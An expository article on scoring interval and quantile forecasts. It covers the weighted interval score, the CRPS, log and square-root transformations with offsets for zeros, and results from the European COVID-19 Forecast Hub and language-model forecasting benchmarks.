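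For counts, the best interval can have a higher probability than its nominal level. The forecaster's best 90% interval for bridge collapses is 0 to 5, although she gives that range a probability of 98%. Stopping at 4 would leave 5.3% above the interval, just over the permitted 5%. Several intervals can also tie for the best expected score. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) gives the example of a count that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At the 80% level, the intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, though they contain the outcome with probabilities from 80% to 100%. An evaluator who prefers the shortest can't use the score to get it.

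### From several quantiles to a whole distribution

An evaluator who collects several intervals can add their scores without spoiling the incentive, because honest reporting minimizes each term. The weighted interval score does this for $K$ central intervals and the median $m$:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\lvert y-m\rvert+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

These weights make the result the average of the $2K+1$ quantile scores. Each term $\frac{\alpha_k}{2}IS_{\alpha_k}$ is half the sum of two quantile scores, and $\frac12\lvert y-m\rvert$ is half the median's quantile score. The terms therefore add up to half the sum of all $2K+1$ scores, and dividing by $K+\frac12$ gives their average.

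Averaging over every level between 0 and 1, instead of a handful, gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It is more familiar in another form, which follows from the quantile score in a few lines. A miss between $q_\tau$ and $y$ is a stretch of the number line, so the charge for it can be spread over the points $x$ in that stretch. A point $x$ below the outcome lies in the stretch for every level $\tau$ up to $F(x)$, at a rate of $2\tau$ each. Adding up those levels gives $\int_0^{F(x)}2\tau\,d\tau=F(x)^2$. A point above the outcome collects $(1-F(x))^2$ in the same way. Therefore

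$$CRPS(F,y)=\int_0^1 QS_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{y}F(x)^2\,dx+\int_y^\infty(1-F(x))^2\,dx.$$

If the forecaster puts all her probability on one number, the integrand is 1 between that number and the outcome and 0 elsewhere, so the CRPS is the absolute error. Her expected CRPS for cargo is better if she submits the full distribution she believes (626,000 tonnes) than if she submits only her median (868,000 tonnes).

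The weighted interval score approximates the CRPS well with a moderate number of quantiles. In a comparison of 26 influenza models, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* found almost perfect agreement between the two scores with 23 quantiles. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked teams for the same 23. Because these include extra quantiles at the extremes, the weighted interval score puts slightly more weight on the tails than the CRPS does.

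### Spread, overprediction and underprediction

The weighted interval score is the sum of spread, overprediction and underprediction. Spread comes from the widths of the intervals. Overprediction comes from the penalties for outcomes below an interval or the median, and underprediction from the penalties for outcomes above an interval or the median. For the forecaster's five cargo quantiles (0.88, 1.43, 2.00, 2.80 and 4.55 million), the parts are as follows, in millions of tonnes.

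| Cargo | Spread | Overprediction | Underprediction | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 2.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| 5.0 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.87 |

The split helps explain why one forecaster beats another. Two of the influenza models had intervals of similar width, but one scored worse because its intervals missed by more. Evaluators sometimes leave the median out. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) does so because it takes its medians from the International Monetary Fund and tests only the intervals built around them.

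*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* cautions against reading a large underprediction figure as evidence of bias, since a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal amounts of underprediction and overprediction. In the cargo example, if the forecaster's belief is exactly right, her expected underprediction is 247,000 tonnes and her expected overprediction is 97,000, because the lognormal distribution has a long upper tail and the rare large misses are all underpredictions.

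### The units remain

All of these penalties are in the unit of the quantity. The expected CRPS of an honest forecast is 626,000 tonnes for the cargo, 0.77 bridges and 11.3 million dollars for the profit. If an evaluator adds these numbers, the sum is still a proper score, because no misreport on any question lowers its expected value. But the cargo forecast accounts for almost all of the sum, as it did with absolute errors.

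*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* accepts that large states get more weight and recommends also looking at average scores separately for each forecast horizon, because errors in long-range forecasts vary more and can dominate. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) collects seven quantiles per question from each forecasting system and ranks the systems by comparing them within each question, without averaging raw scores across questions. Qin and Andriushchenko and *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) instead compute the interval score on a log scale.

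### Choosing the scale

Taking logarithms is one case of a general result. Let $g$ be any nondecreasing function, and replace the distance between $q$ and $y$ in the quantile score with the distance between $g(q)$ and $g(y)$:

$$QS_{\tau,g}(q,y)=\begin{cases}2\tau\,(g(y)-g(q)) & \text{if } y>q,\\ 2(1-\tau)\,(g(q)-g(y)) & \text{if } y\le q.\end{cases}$$

If $g$ is smooth, the slope of the expected penalty becomes $2g'(q)(F(q)-\tau)$. Since $g'(q)$ is never negative, reporting the honest $\tau$-quantile still minimizes the expected penalty. No other report does so if $g$ is strictly increasing, the belief has a single $\tau$-quantile and the expected value of $g(Y)$ is finite.

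Conversely, under mild regularity conditions, every score that makes the honest quantile a best report has this form, a result Gneiting credits to W. Thomson (1979) and Marco Saerens (2000). *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* (2025) gives the same family as the general class. An evaluator who wants honest quantiles can therefore change the scale used to measure distance, but little else. Percentage error at the median, $\lvert q-y\rvert/y$, falls outside the family because it isn't a difference between two values of one function.

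*Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) describes the generalised interval score as applying a function $g$ to the outcome and both ends of the interval, then scoring as usual. The choice of $g$ determines how much large quantities count. Suppose two median forecasts are each 4.3% too high, one for the port and one for the jetty a hundredth of its size. If the quantile score is transformed in the same way, the port's penalty is 100 times the jetty's when $g(x) = x$, and the two are equal when $g(x) = \log x$.

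| $g(x)$ | Port: forecast 2.4 million, outcome 2.3 million | Jetty: forecast 24,000, outcome 23,000 | Port's penalty as a multiple of the jetty's |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 32.6 | 3.26 | 10 |
| $\ln x$ | 0.043 | 0.043 | 1 |

More generally, if $g$ is the power $x^b$ with $b$ above zero, the port counts $100^b$ times as much as the jetty. An evaluator who thinks big ports should count for more, but not a hundred times more, can choose $b$ between 0 and 1.

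The idea reached a wider audience through a short LessWrong post. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, points out that the penalty $S+20D$ gets people to report honest 90% intervals, where $S$ is the size of the interval and $D$ the distance by which it misses. This is the interval score with $2/\alpha=20$. Garrabrant recommends measuring both in logarithms so that the lower end of the interval stays important. A reader who posts as gjm supplied the proof by differentiation, and another, Blake Riley, gave a general form for central intervals. As a penalty it is

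$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,(g(u)-g(l))+\begin{cases}g(l)-g(y) & \text{if } y<l,\\ 0 & \text{if } l\le y\le u,\\ g(y)-g(u) & \text{if } y>u.\end{cases}$$

Riley's printed formula has the wrong sign on the width and uses $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/2$, so anyone who copies it will reward forecasters for infinitely wide intervals. Riley also says that all rules for such intervals have this form, but that form is slightly too narrow. Brehmer and Gneiting (*Bernoulli*) let each end of the interval have its own weight and function $g$, and explain that essentially every strictly honest score is equivalent to a score of this kind.

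They also show that if adding the same amount to the forecast and the outcome must leave the penalty unchanged, $g$ has to be linear. If the score must also penalize misses above and below the interval equally, only the ordinary interval score is left. The first property is useful in epidemic forecasting, because a forecast of next week's new deaths then gets the same score as the matching forecast of cumulative deaths, which differs from it only by a known number. If $g$ is nonlinear, the two scores differ.

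No single $g$ gives a useful unit-free score for quantities that can be negative, zero or positive, such as profit. Changing the unit multiplies every value by some $c$, so the penalty stays the same only if $g(cx)-g(cy)=g(x)-g(y)$ for every $c>0$. Setting $y=0$ gives $g(cx)=g(x)$, so $g$ would have to be constant on each side of zero, and the score would depend only on the signs of the forecast and the outcome.

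Riley suggests a compromise for such quantities, with $g(x)=x/10$ between −10 and 10 and $\pm\log_{10}\lvert x\rvert$ beyond. It works for losses and zeros, but the result depends on the unit of measurement. The forecaster's 90% interval for the profit, −28 to 38 million dollars, is 3.0 wide on this scale if the evaluator counts in millions and 9.0 wide in thousands. Riley also proposes moving the origin to suit the subject, for example to the present year for questions about dates. The evaluator therefore has to choose an origin and a scale for each type of question before seeing the outcomes.

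### Intervals with unstated ends

So far "90% interval" has meant the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles. Infinitely many other ranges also have a probability of 90%, and people who ask for a 90% interval often don't specify which one they want. The shortest for the cargo is 0.62 to 3.91 million tonnes, which leaves 1% below and 9% above. It is 0.38 million tonnes narrower than the central interval, but its expected interval score is worse, at 5.35 million against 4.99 million, because only the 5% and 95% quantiles minimize the expected score.

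In *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) consider an evaluator who knows the target probability but not which quantiles the forecasters used. They want a penalty that the evaluator can calculate without knowing the true distribution, and that is lowest for the shortest correctly calibrated interval. They find that the popular candidates generally don't meet both requirements. In one example, the outcome is a fraction whose probability is highest near zero. The shortest 75% interval has a length of 0.13 and contains the outcome 75% of the time. A rival interval has a length of 0.19 and contains it 70% of the time, but gets a better interval score (0.26 against 0.29, where lower is better) because its ends are closer to the central quantiles.

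Another candidate penalizes an interval in proportion to its width and gives a fixed bonus if it contains the outcome, ignoring the size of any miss. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of width and a bonus of 1, the honest 90% interval has an expected penalty of $3.29\lambda\sigma-0.9$. An interval of zero width has an expected penalty of 0, which is lower when $\sigma$ is large enough, so forecasters score best by pretending to be certain about the hardest questions. The choice of unit can also cause this. With $\lambda=0.01$, the honest interval for the profit beats a single point if the evaluator measures profit in millions of dollars, but loses to it in thousands.

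Brehmer and Gneiting prove that for many realistic sets of possible beliefs, no score can make the shortest interval the unique best report. In one of their examples, a forecaster spreads half of her probability evenly over the range 0 to 1 and the other half thinly over 2 to 5. Her shortest 50% interval is 0 to 1. If she moves a tiny part of the first half to the range 1 to 2, the interval 0 to 1 no longer reaches 50%, and the shortest one that does is 0 to 2. Under a score that rewarded the shortest interval, 0 to 1 would need a clearly lower expected penalty than 0 to 2 before the move and a higher one after it, however small the move. This is impossible because expected penalties change gradually as beliefs change. The question remains open for some families of distributions, including mixtures of bell curves.

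Askanazi and colleagues would rather have forecasters submit full densities, while Brehmer and Gneiting recommend asking for central intervals. Central intervals have another advantage for mixed quantities. Taking logarithms of the ends of a central interval in tonnes gives the ends of the central interval on the log scale, because an increasing transformation maps each quantile to the same quantile on the new scale. The shortest interval does change with the scale, so a forecaster would have to know the transformation $g$ before reporting it. Asking for the 5% and 95% quantiles avoids this.

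### Training rules that give up some honesty

Proper interval scores can discourage beginners. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes problems that arose in building a practice app, Calibrate Your Judgment, with the Open Philanthropy Project. A player can lose so many points on one terrible answer that they never recover. A player who gives a huge interval to admit knowing nothing gets a huge penalty. An outcome in the exact middle of the interval earns no more points than one at the very edge, and players may lose points for an interval that contains the answer.

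These complaints are hard to fix within the honest family, because the same function $g$ prices both the width and the misses. Greenberg therefore leaves the family. Let $w$ be the interval's width and $d$ the distance by which it misses, both divided by a constant. For 90% intervals the proper penalty is $20d+w$. Greenberg's penalty for a miss is

$$20d+\frac{d}{1+d}\,w,$$

which falls to zero as the outcome approaches the edge of the interval. A hit has a negative penalty, in other words a reward, of

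$$10\times\frac{4p(1-p)}{1+w},$$

where $p$ is the outcome's position in the interval, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The reward can reach 10 points for a very narrow interval centred on the outcome, and it shrinks towards zero as the interval grows. The "distance" version measures in ordinary units, with a constant of 100, and suits dates and percentages. The "order of magnitude" version measures in logarithms, and its constant makes a factor of 100 count as one unit. The app finally widens every interval a little before scoring, so that an answer on the edge still earns points, and caps the loss on any question at 57.3 points.

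Players get a bounded score whose sign usually shows whether they were right. The drawback, which Greenberg acknowledges, is that neither rule is proper. Before the final widening, the order-of-magnitude rule rewards the forecaster for overstating her uncertainty about the first port. The "90% interval" with the highest expected score is about 0.57 to 7.05 million tonnes, which she thinks has a 99% chance of containing the true value. The widening can instead reward her for understating her uncertainty. It multiplies the lower end by 0.6 and the upper end by 1.4, which makes her honest interval for the more predictable second port, 1.84 to 2.17 million, far too wide. She expects 7.9 points for reporting that interval and 8.3 points for reporting one of almost zero width at 2.18 million.

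Players who haven't studied the formula are unlikely to find these strategies, and they have little reason to look for them in a game with no prizes. The risk is greater with players who practise for a long time, since they may gradually learn to give the intervals that score best instead of intervals that contain the answer 90% of the time. An organiser who pays forecasters or ranks them in public should use the proper version, even though its scores are less intuitive.

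## Scoring on a logarithmic scale

An evaluator who measures distances in logarithms gives the port and the small jetty equal weight, at least when scoring a single quantile. To score a whole predictive distribution, the evaluator takes logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome, then compares the two with an ordinary penalty such as the CRPS. This approach has become popular in epidemiology, where the same model may have to forecast a dozen deaths in one country and thousands in another. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*.

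### Transform first, then score

Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function that the evaluator fixes in advance, and let $Z=g(Y)$, where $Y$ is the cargo. If $g$ is the natural logarithm, a cargo of 2 million tonnes becomes 14.5. The forecaster's belief about $Y$ implies a distribution for $Z$, and so does the distribution she reports for $Y$. The evaluator scores the distribution implied by her report against $g(y)$. The CRPS is strictly proper for $Z$, as for any other quantity, so her expected penalty is lowest when that distribution matches her belief about $Z$. Because $g$ is invertible, the two match only if she reported her true belief about $Y$.

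The transformation therefore just replaces "how many tonnes?" with "what will the logarithm of the tonnage be?", and she may answer in tonnes because the evaluator does the conversion. It does change how much each mistake costs. Substituting $g$ into the integral form of the CRPS gives

$$CRPS(F_g,g(y))=\int_{-\infty}^{y}F(x)^2\,g'(x)\,dx+\int_y^\infty(1-F(x))^2\,g'(x)\,dx,$$

where $F_g$ is the forecast on the new scale. This is the ordinary CRPS with a weight of $g'(x)$ on each stretch of the number line. For the logarithm the weight is $1/x$, so a tonne near 1 million counts twice as much as a tonne near 2 million.

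If $g$ isn't strictly increasing, the score is still proper but no longer strictly proper. An evaluator who records every cargo above 3 million tonnes as "3 million" can't distinguish two forecasts that differ only above that point. Bosse and colleagues also require that $g$ not depend on anything unknown when the forecaster reports. This allows dividing the forecast and the outcome by the population or by last year's cargo, but not by this year's cargo, which leads to the bias of percentage error.

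They suspect that dividing by a feature of the forecast itself, such as its mean, can also make a score improper, though they know of no theoretical argument. A short argument works for positive quantities. Suppose a forecaster raises every value in her honest cargo forecast by 1%. Her expected CRPS hardly changes, because the honest forecast minimizes it, but the mean she divides by rises by 1%. She can therefore improve her expected score by exaggerating.

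Taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself, instead of logging the forecast and outcome before scoring, makes the score improper. Bosse and colleagues simulated an outcome whose logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scored lognormal forecasts that had the right centre but various spreads. Both the ordinary CRPS and the CRPS of the logged values were lowest for the true spread of 1. The logarithm of the CRPS was lowest for a spread of 0.9, so an overconfident forecast scored best.

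This happens because, on a logarithmic scale, cutting a penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 is worth as much as cutting one from 2 to 1. A forecaster can gain by being almost exactly right now and then, even if her misses get worse. With counts, this incentive has no limit. If she claims to be certain that two bridges will collapse, she has a 27% chance of a CRPS of exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so her expected penalty is also minus infinity, which no honest forecast can match. Claiming to be certain of nine collapses, an outcome she thinks has a 0.02% chance, would give her the same expected penalty.

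A geometric mean of penalties on individual questions has the same flaw, since it ranks forecasters by their average log penalty. The flaw mostly disappears if the evaluator first averages the penalties over many questions and then takes the geometric mean of a few of these averages, because a single forecast has little effect on each average.

Transforming does change the best report when the evaluator wants a single number and squares the error. *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* proves that the best report is then $g^{-1}(\mathbb{E}[g(Y)])$, the average of the transformed values converted back to the original scale. For the cargo this is 2.27 million tonnes with no transformation, 2.13 million with a square root and 2.00 million with a logarithm. If the evaluator asks for the mean but scores it by squared log error, a forecaster who reports the mean will do worse on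 average than one who reports 2.00 million. Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem.

### Relative error and growth rates

One reason to choose the logarithm is that it turns absolute error into something close to a fractional error. For a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\lvert \ln x-\ln y\rvert=\left\lvert \ln\frac{x}{y}\right\rvert\approx\left\lvert\frac{x}{y}-1\right\rvert=\frac{\lvert x-y\rvert}{y},$$

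because $\ln r$ is close to $r-1$ when $r$ is close to 1. Ana's cargo forecast, which was 4.3% too high, has a log error of 0.043.

For larger misses, the fractional errors disagree, and log error stays closest to symmetric percentage error. A forecast of double the outcome has a log error of 0.69 and a symmetric percentage error of 67%, and a forecast of triple the outcome has errors of 1.10 and 100%. Beyond that the two separate, because only symmetric percentage error has an upper limit. Bosse and colleagues accordingly interpret the CRPS on a log scale as a version of symmetric percentage error for full distributions. The log-scale CRPS is better behaved because it rewards an honest distribution. *Evolving with Open Worlds* has each forecasting system report a mean and scores it by symmetric percentage error. For a skewed quantity like the cargo, a system then gets a better expected score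 by reporting 2.00 million tonnes than by reporting its honest mean of 2.27 million.

A second reason applies to things that grow or shrink by a proportion in each period, as epidemics do. Suppose a count starts at a known value $y_0$ and grows at an average rate $r$ for a time $t$, so that $y=y_0e^{rt}$. A forecaster who expects the rate $\hat r$ predicts $y_0e^{\hat r t}$, and her log error is

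$$\lvert \ln(y_0e^{\hat r t})-\ln(y_0e^{rt})\rvert=t\,\lvert\hat r-r\rvert.$$

The starting value cancels, leaving the error in the growth rate times the length of the forecast. The score therefore directly measures how well a model predicts the speed of an outbreak.

Absolute error penalizes overestimating a growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose there are 100 cases today and the true growth rate is 0.3 a week, so there will be 182 cases in two weeks. A forecaster who assumes a rate of 0.2 predicts 149 cases and is off by 33. One who assumes 0.4 predicts 223 and is off by 40. Both misjudged the rate by 0.1, but the first forecaster's absolute error is 18% smaller. The log error is 0.2 for both.

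An evaluator can get a similar effect by dividing every forecast and outcome by the last observed count, which scores the multiple by which cases grew. Scoring each week's growth over the previous week would be more informative, but the quantiles of each week's count aren't enough to do this, because the ratio of two medians isn't generally the median of the ratio.

### When the penalties come out equal

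Bosse and colleagues' remaining argument concerns the weight of each question. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS is half the average distance between two independent draws from her distribution. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two draws has standard deviation $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ and average size $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[CRPS]=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

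The expected penalty is thus proportional to the standard deviation, which usually increases with the size of the quantity. To find out what a transformation does to it, approximate $g$ by a straight line near the mean $\mu$:

$$g(Y)\approx g(\mu)+g'(\mu)(Y-\mu),$$

so the standard deviation of $g(Y)$ is about $g'(\mu)\,\sigma$.

For the logarithm, $g'(\mu)=1/\mu$, and the expected CRPS is about $\sigma/(\mu\sqrt\pi)$. If the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, so that $\sigma^2=c\mu^2$, this becomes $\sqrt{c/\pi}$, which does not depend on the size of the quantity. This proportionality is plausible in an epidemic if a model predicts growth rates equally well whether there are few cases or many.

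For counts of independent events, the variance, not the standard deviation, is proportional to the mean: $\sigma^2=c\mu$, with $c=1$ for a Poisson distribution. The square root is a better transformation for these counts. Its slope is $1/(2\sqrt\mu)$, so the transformed counts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt c/2$ and an expected CRPS of $\sqrt{c/\pi}/2$, whatever the mean. Taking logarithms instead makes small quantities dominate the score, because the expected CRPS is about 0.056 for a Poisson mean of 100 and 0.0056 for a mean of 10,000.

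Bosse and colleagues checked the approximations by simulating forecasters who knew the true distribution. The log scale gave nearly constant penalties for large counts from a negative binomial distribution, a common model of disease counts in which the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the mean. The square root gave constant penalties for Poisson counts. Neither transformation gave constant penalties for a quantity whose variance was the same at every size, but such a quantity needs no transformation. The straight-line approximation also requires a fairly narrow distribution, so it is poor for the bridges, whose mean is 2.

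Easy questions still count for less than hard ones on the log scale. The honest forecaster expects a penalty of 0.282 for both the port and the jetty, but only 0.028 for the second port, which has long contracts.

### The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Bosse and colleagues tested the method on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many teams. They used forecasts submitted between March 2021 and December 2022 by the seven models that had predicted both cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 countries on at least 46 dates. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles. They added 1 to every value before taking the logarithm, and scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score. They removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies and fewer than 0.2% of each model's forecasts for being wildly wrong, so the data were cleaner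 than an evaluator would normally have.

Fitting the relationship $\text{score}\propto\text{median forecast}^{\beta}$ helps show which transformation suits the data. A $\beta$ of 1 means that penalties grow in proportion to the quantity and favours the logarithm, while a $\beta$ of 0.5 favours the square root. After the transformation, a straight line can be fitted to the new scores against the log of the median forecast. A slope of zero means that the scores no longer rise or fall with the size of the quantity.

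| Weeks ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases: $\beta$ before transforming | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.855 | 0.837 |
| Cases: slope after taking logs | −0.024 | −0.031 | −0.037 | −0.036 |
| Deaths: $\beta$ before transforming | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.891 |
| Deaths: slope after taking logs | −0.035 | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

The exponents are much closer to 1 than to 0.5, and the small negative slopes mean that the logarithm slightly overcorrects. After a square root, the slopes were all positive. For two-week case forecasts with medians of 10 and 100,000, an exponent of 0.877 makes the larger quantity's score about 3,200 times as high on the original scale. Bosse and colleagues found that the scores still differ by more than a factor of ten after a square root, but only by a factor of about two after a logarithm.

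The change of scale hardly affected which model did best on any single question, but it did change the averages, more so for forecasts further ahead. The hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' submissions, ranked first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model moved up because it tended to overshoot, which log scoring penalizes less. The hub's simple baseline model moved down because it often gave a lot of probability to zero.

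The two scales also penalize errors most heavily at different times. In Germany, forecasts that kept rising after the May 2022 peak added a lot to the total score on the original scale and much less on the log scale. In July 2021, when case numbers were low, forecasts that missed the coming upswing were penalized heavily on the log scale but only lightly on the original scale. The log scale's emphasis would suit an early warning system, but might not suit a hospital planning beds for the peak.

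### Counts that can be zero

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and there is a 13.5% chance that no bridge collapses. The usual remedy is to score $\ln(x+a)$, where $a$ is a positive offset. This function is still fixed and increasing, so the score remains strictly proper. It weights each part of the scale by $1/(x+a)$, which is close to the logarithm's $1/x$ when $x$ is much larger than $a$ and nearly constant when $x$ is much smaller, so below the offset the score works like ordinary absolute distance. Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the offset makes little difference once $x$ is more than five times $a$, and a negligible difference beyond fifty times $a$.

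For small counts, the penalty depends mostly on the choice of $a$. The table gives penalties for the forecaster's honest Poisson distribution, using the CRPS on the scale $\ln(x+a)$.

| Offset $a$ | Penalty if no bridge collapses | Penalty if five collapse | Expected penalty | Weight compared with cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.07 | 0.73 | 0.571 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.282 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.064 | 0.23 |

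With an offset of 1, the bridge question happens to count exactly as much as the cargo question. With an offset of 0.1 it counts twice as much, and with an offset of 10 it counts less than a quarter as much. The offset has almost no effect on the cargo question, where 10 tonnes are negligible.

The offset also determines which mistakes matter within the question. She thinks a year with no collapse is nearly four times as likely as a year with exactly five. With $a=0.1$, though, her penalty is almost three times as large for a year with none as for a year with five, because the distance from 0 to 1 on this scale is 2.40 and the distance from 4 to 5 is 0.22. At that offset, about half of her expected penalty comes from uncertainty over whether there will be any collapse, compared with 29% for $a=1$ and 18% for $a=10$. On the original scale the share is 15%, so a large offset removes most of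 the logarithm's effect.

Bosse and colleagues saw the same effect between countries in the European data. With an offset of $a=0.001$, the smallest countries had the highest average scores for both cases and deaths. With an offset of ten times the median observation (101,630 for cases and 530 for deaths), the weights were similar to those on the original scale. They recommend plotting each location's average score for several offsets and choosing the offset whose weights match the evaluator's priorities.

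Forecasts that give zero a substantial probability are still a problem on a logarithmic scale. Without an offset, a forecast with any probability at exactly zero receives an infinite penalty for every positive outcome, because the integral of the weight $1/x$ diverges near zero. With an offset, the penalty is finite but can still be large. For example, 50% intervals of 0 to 100 and 50 to 150 weekly cases are both 100 cases wide. Their widths are 4.6 and 1.1 on the scale $\ln(x+1)$, and 2.4 and 1.0 on the scale $\ln(x+10)$.

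The hub's baseline model fell in the rankings for this reason. In July 2021, some of its 50% intervals for Germany included zero. The penalty was arguably justified, because these forecasts allowed for a large country's epidemic to vanish within weeks. In small places, however, zero is a sensible forecast, so evaluators should use a larger offset.

An offset also makes the score depend partly on the unit again, since adding 1 adds one tonne to a figure in tonnes but a million tonnes to a figure in millions of tonnes. Ana's cargo forecast of 2.4 million tonnes against an outcome of 2.3 million has a log error of 0.043 with the first offset and 0.030 with the second. Evaluators who apply $\ln(x+1)$ to a mixed set of questions in whatever units the questions happen to use are therefore unintentionally changing how much each question counts.

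### Quantities that can be negative

Adding a small offset before taking the logarithm doesn't help with profit, which could well be −30 million dollars. The signed logarithm, $\operatorname{sign}(x)\ln(1+\lvert x\rvert)$, can handle such values. It applies the logarithm to the size of a number and then restores its sign. It is strictly increasing, so transforming with it keeps the score strictly proper.

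In *CIVWORLDBENCH*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) test language models on forecasts about Freeciv, an open-source strategy game with computer-controlled civilizations. The benchmark covers 475 simulated worlds, and in its quantity task the models forecast five quantiles for each of eleven quantities at two dates. The benchmark applies the signed logarithm to each civilization's treasury and population and to the growth of its culture score. It leaves most of the other quantities untransformed and divides their quantile scores by a fixed scale instead.

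The signed logarithm, like the scale Riley proposed for such quantities, depends heavily on the unit. These are the expected penalties for the forecaster's honest profit distribution.

| Unit for profit | Expected CRPS | Weight compared with cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 8.1 | 29 |
| Thousands of dollars | 4.8 | 17 |
| Millions of dollars | 1.5 | 5 |
| Units of 20 million dollars | 0.35 | 1.3 |

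If the evaluator measures profit in dollars, the step from losing one dollar to earning one dollar is 1.39 long on the logarithmic scale, longer than the step from a profit of 10 million to one of 30 million. The score then depends mostly on whether the forecaster gets the sign right. Choosing a unit close to the typical size of the quantity, here the standard deviation of 20 million, avoids this problem, but it is already a form of dividing by a scale. The problem is milder in a game whose designers fixed the unit of gold than in a collection of real-world questions.

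### Language models on a log scale

QuantSightBench, which Qin and Andriushchenko published in April 2026, scores language models' forecasts on a logarithmic scale. Its questions concern events between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 older news articles before answering. The main score is the mean log interval score, which is the average log-scale interval score of a model's 90% intervals.

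Strong models averaged around 7, with 7.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.32 for GPT-5.4. Assuming natural logarithms, the honest cargo forecast has an expected score of 2.06. A calibrated forecaster would average 7 only if the typical uncertainty were a factor of about 5.5 in either direction. The models' intervals weren't that wide, and even the best model's intervals contained the outcome only 79.1% of the time, so misses must account for much of the total. Each miss adds 20 times the log distance, so an outcome ten times the interval's upper end adds 46. Answering in millions when the answer should be in single units can add about 276, and doing so on one question in a hundred would raise the average by nearly 3.

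The results were worst for very large and very small quantities. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the outcomes between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' intervals contained fewer than half of the latter. The average score for those large quantities exceeded 10 for most models and reached 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Several models also scored poorly on outcomes between 0 and 1.

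Qin and Andriushchenko think fractional quantities may be hard because they require reasoning about proportions. The log scale could also be part of the explanation. A forecaster unsure whether a rate will be 0.1% or 0.4% has the same log uncertainty as one unsure whether a city has 1 million or 4 million people, and small rates are often uncertain by a factor like this. The log scale can't explain the drop in coverage at large sizes, because taking logarithms doesn't change whether an interval contains the outcome.

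The formula has no offset, and Qin and Andriushchenko don't explain how they score a zero. This matters for counts such as deaths or arrests, where a careful forecaster may want an interval that starts at zero. On a plain logarithmic scale, that interval would be infinitely wide. Their prompt also asks for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound without specifying the 5% and 95% quantiles, so a model that gave the shortest 90% interval would follow the instructions and get a worse score.

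The eleven models are no longer the newest. Li and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in October 2026. On QuantSightBench, newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may well exceed 79.1%. Testing them fairly would need new questions, because they may have seen the answers to the existing ones. Qin and Andriushchenko avoided this problem by only including models whose training data ended before September 2025.

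FermiEval, the benchmark in *LLMs are Overconfident* (October 2025), avoids the problem of zeros by using only questions about orders of magnitude. The questions come from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. For example, the answer to how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania is $10^{13}$. The model gives two whole numbers, the exponents of the lower and upper ends of its interval, and the interval score applies to these exponents. An answer smaller than one has a negative exponent.

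The nominal 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. GPT-4o mini's coverage barely changed with the requested level, at 63% for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. At the 99% level, each power of ten between the answer and the interval adds 200 to the score. GPT-4o mini's average score was 238, so the answers it missed were on average at most 3.3 powers of ten outside its intervals. An honest forecaster's coverage would, if anything, exceed the nominal level, because interval ends restricted to whole exponents usually have to include a little extra probability.

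Much of the penalty came from intervals that were too narrow, rather than from poor guesses. The researchers used 500 of the questions to measure how far the answers fell outside the intervals, then widened every interval on another 500 by the same number of powers of ten. In ordinary units, this divides the lower end and multiplies the upper end by a constant factor. The average score improved by 25% at the 90% level and by 59% at the 99% level. These were small, inexpensive models even at the time, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a log-scale interval score is very sensitive to overconfidence and that a simple correction can remove much of it.

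### When the large outcomes matter most

Log scoring reflects a judgment about which errors matter, and for many users that judgment is wrong. Like percentage error, it treats forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur as no worse than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. This can change a ranking, as the port and the jetty show. Suppose the port handles 2 million tonnes and the jetty 20,000.

| | Port forecast | Jetty forecast | Total error, tonnes | Total log error |
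|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 2,400,000 | 20,400 | 400,400 | 0.20 |
| Forecaster D | 2,100,000 | 26,000 | 106,000 | 0.31 |

A shipping company would do better with D, whose errors in tonnes are about a quarter the size of C's, but C scores better on the log scale because of the jetty.

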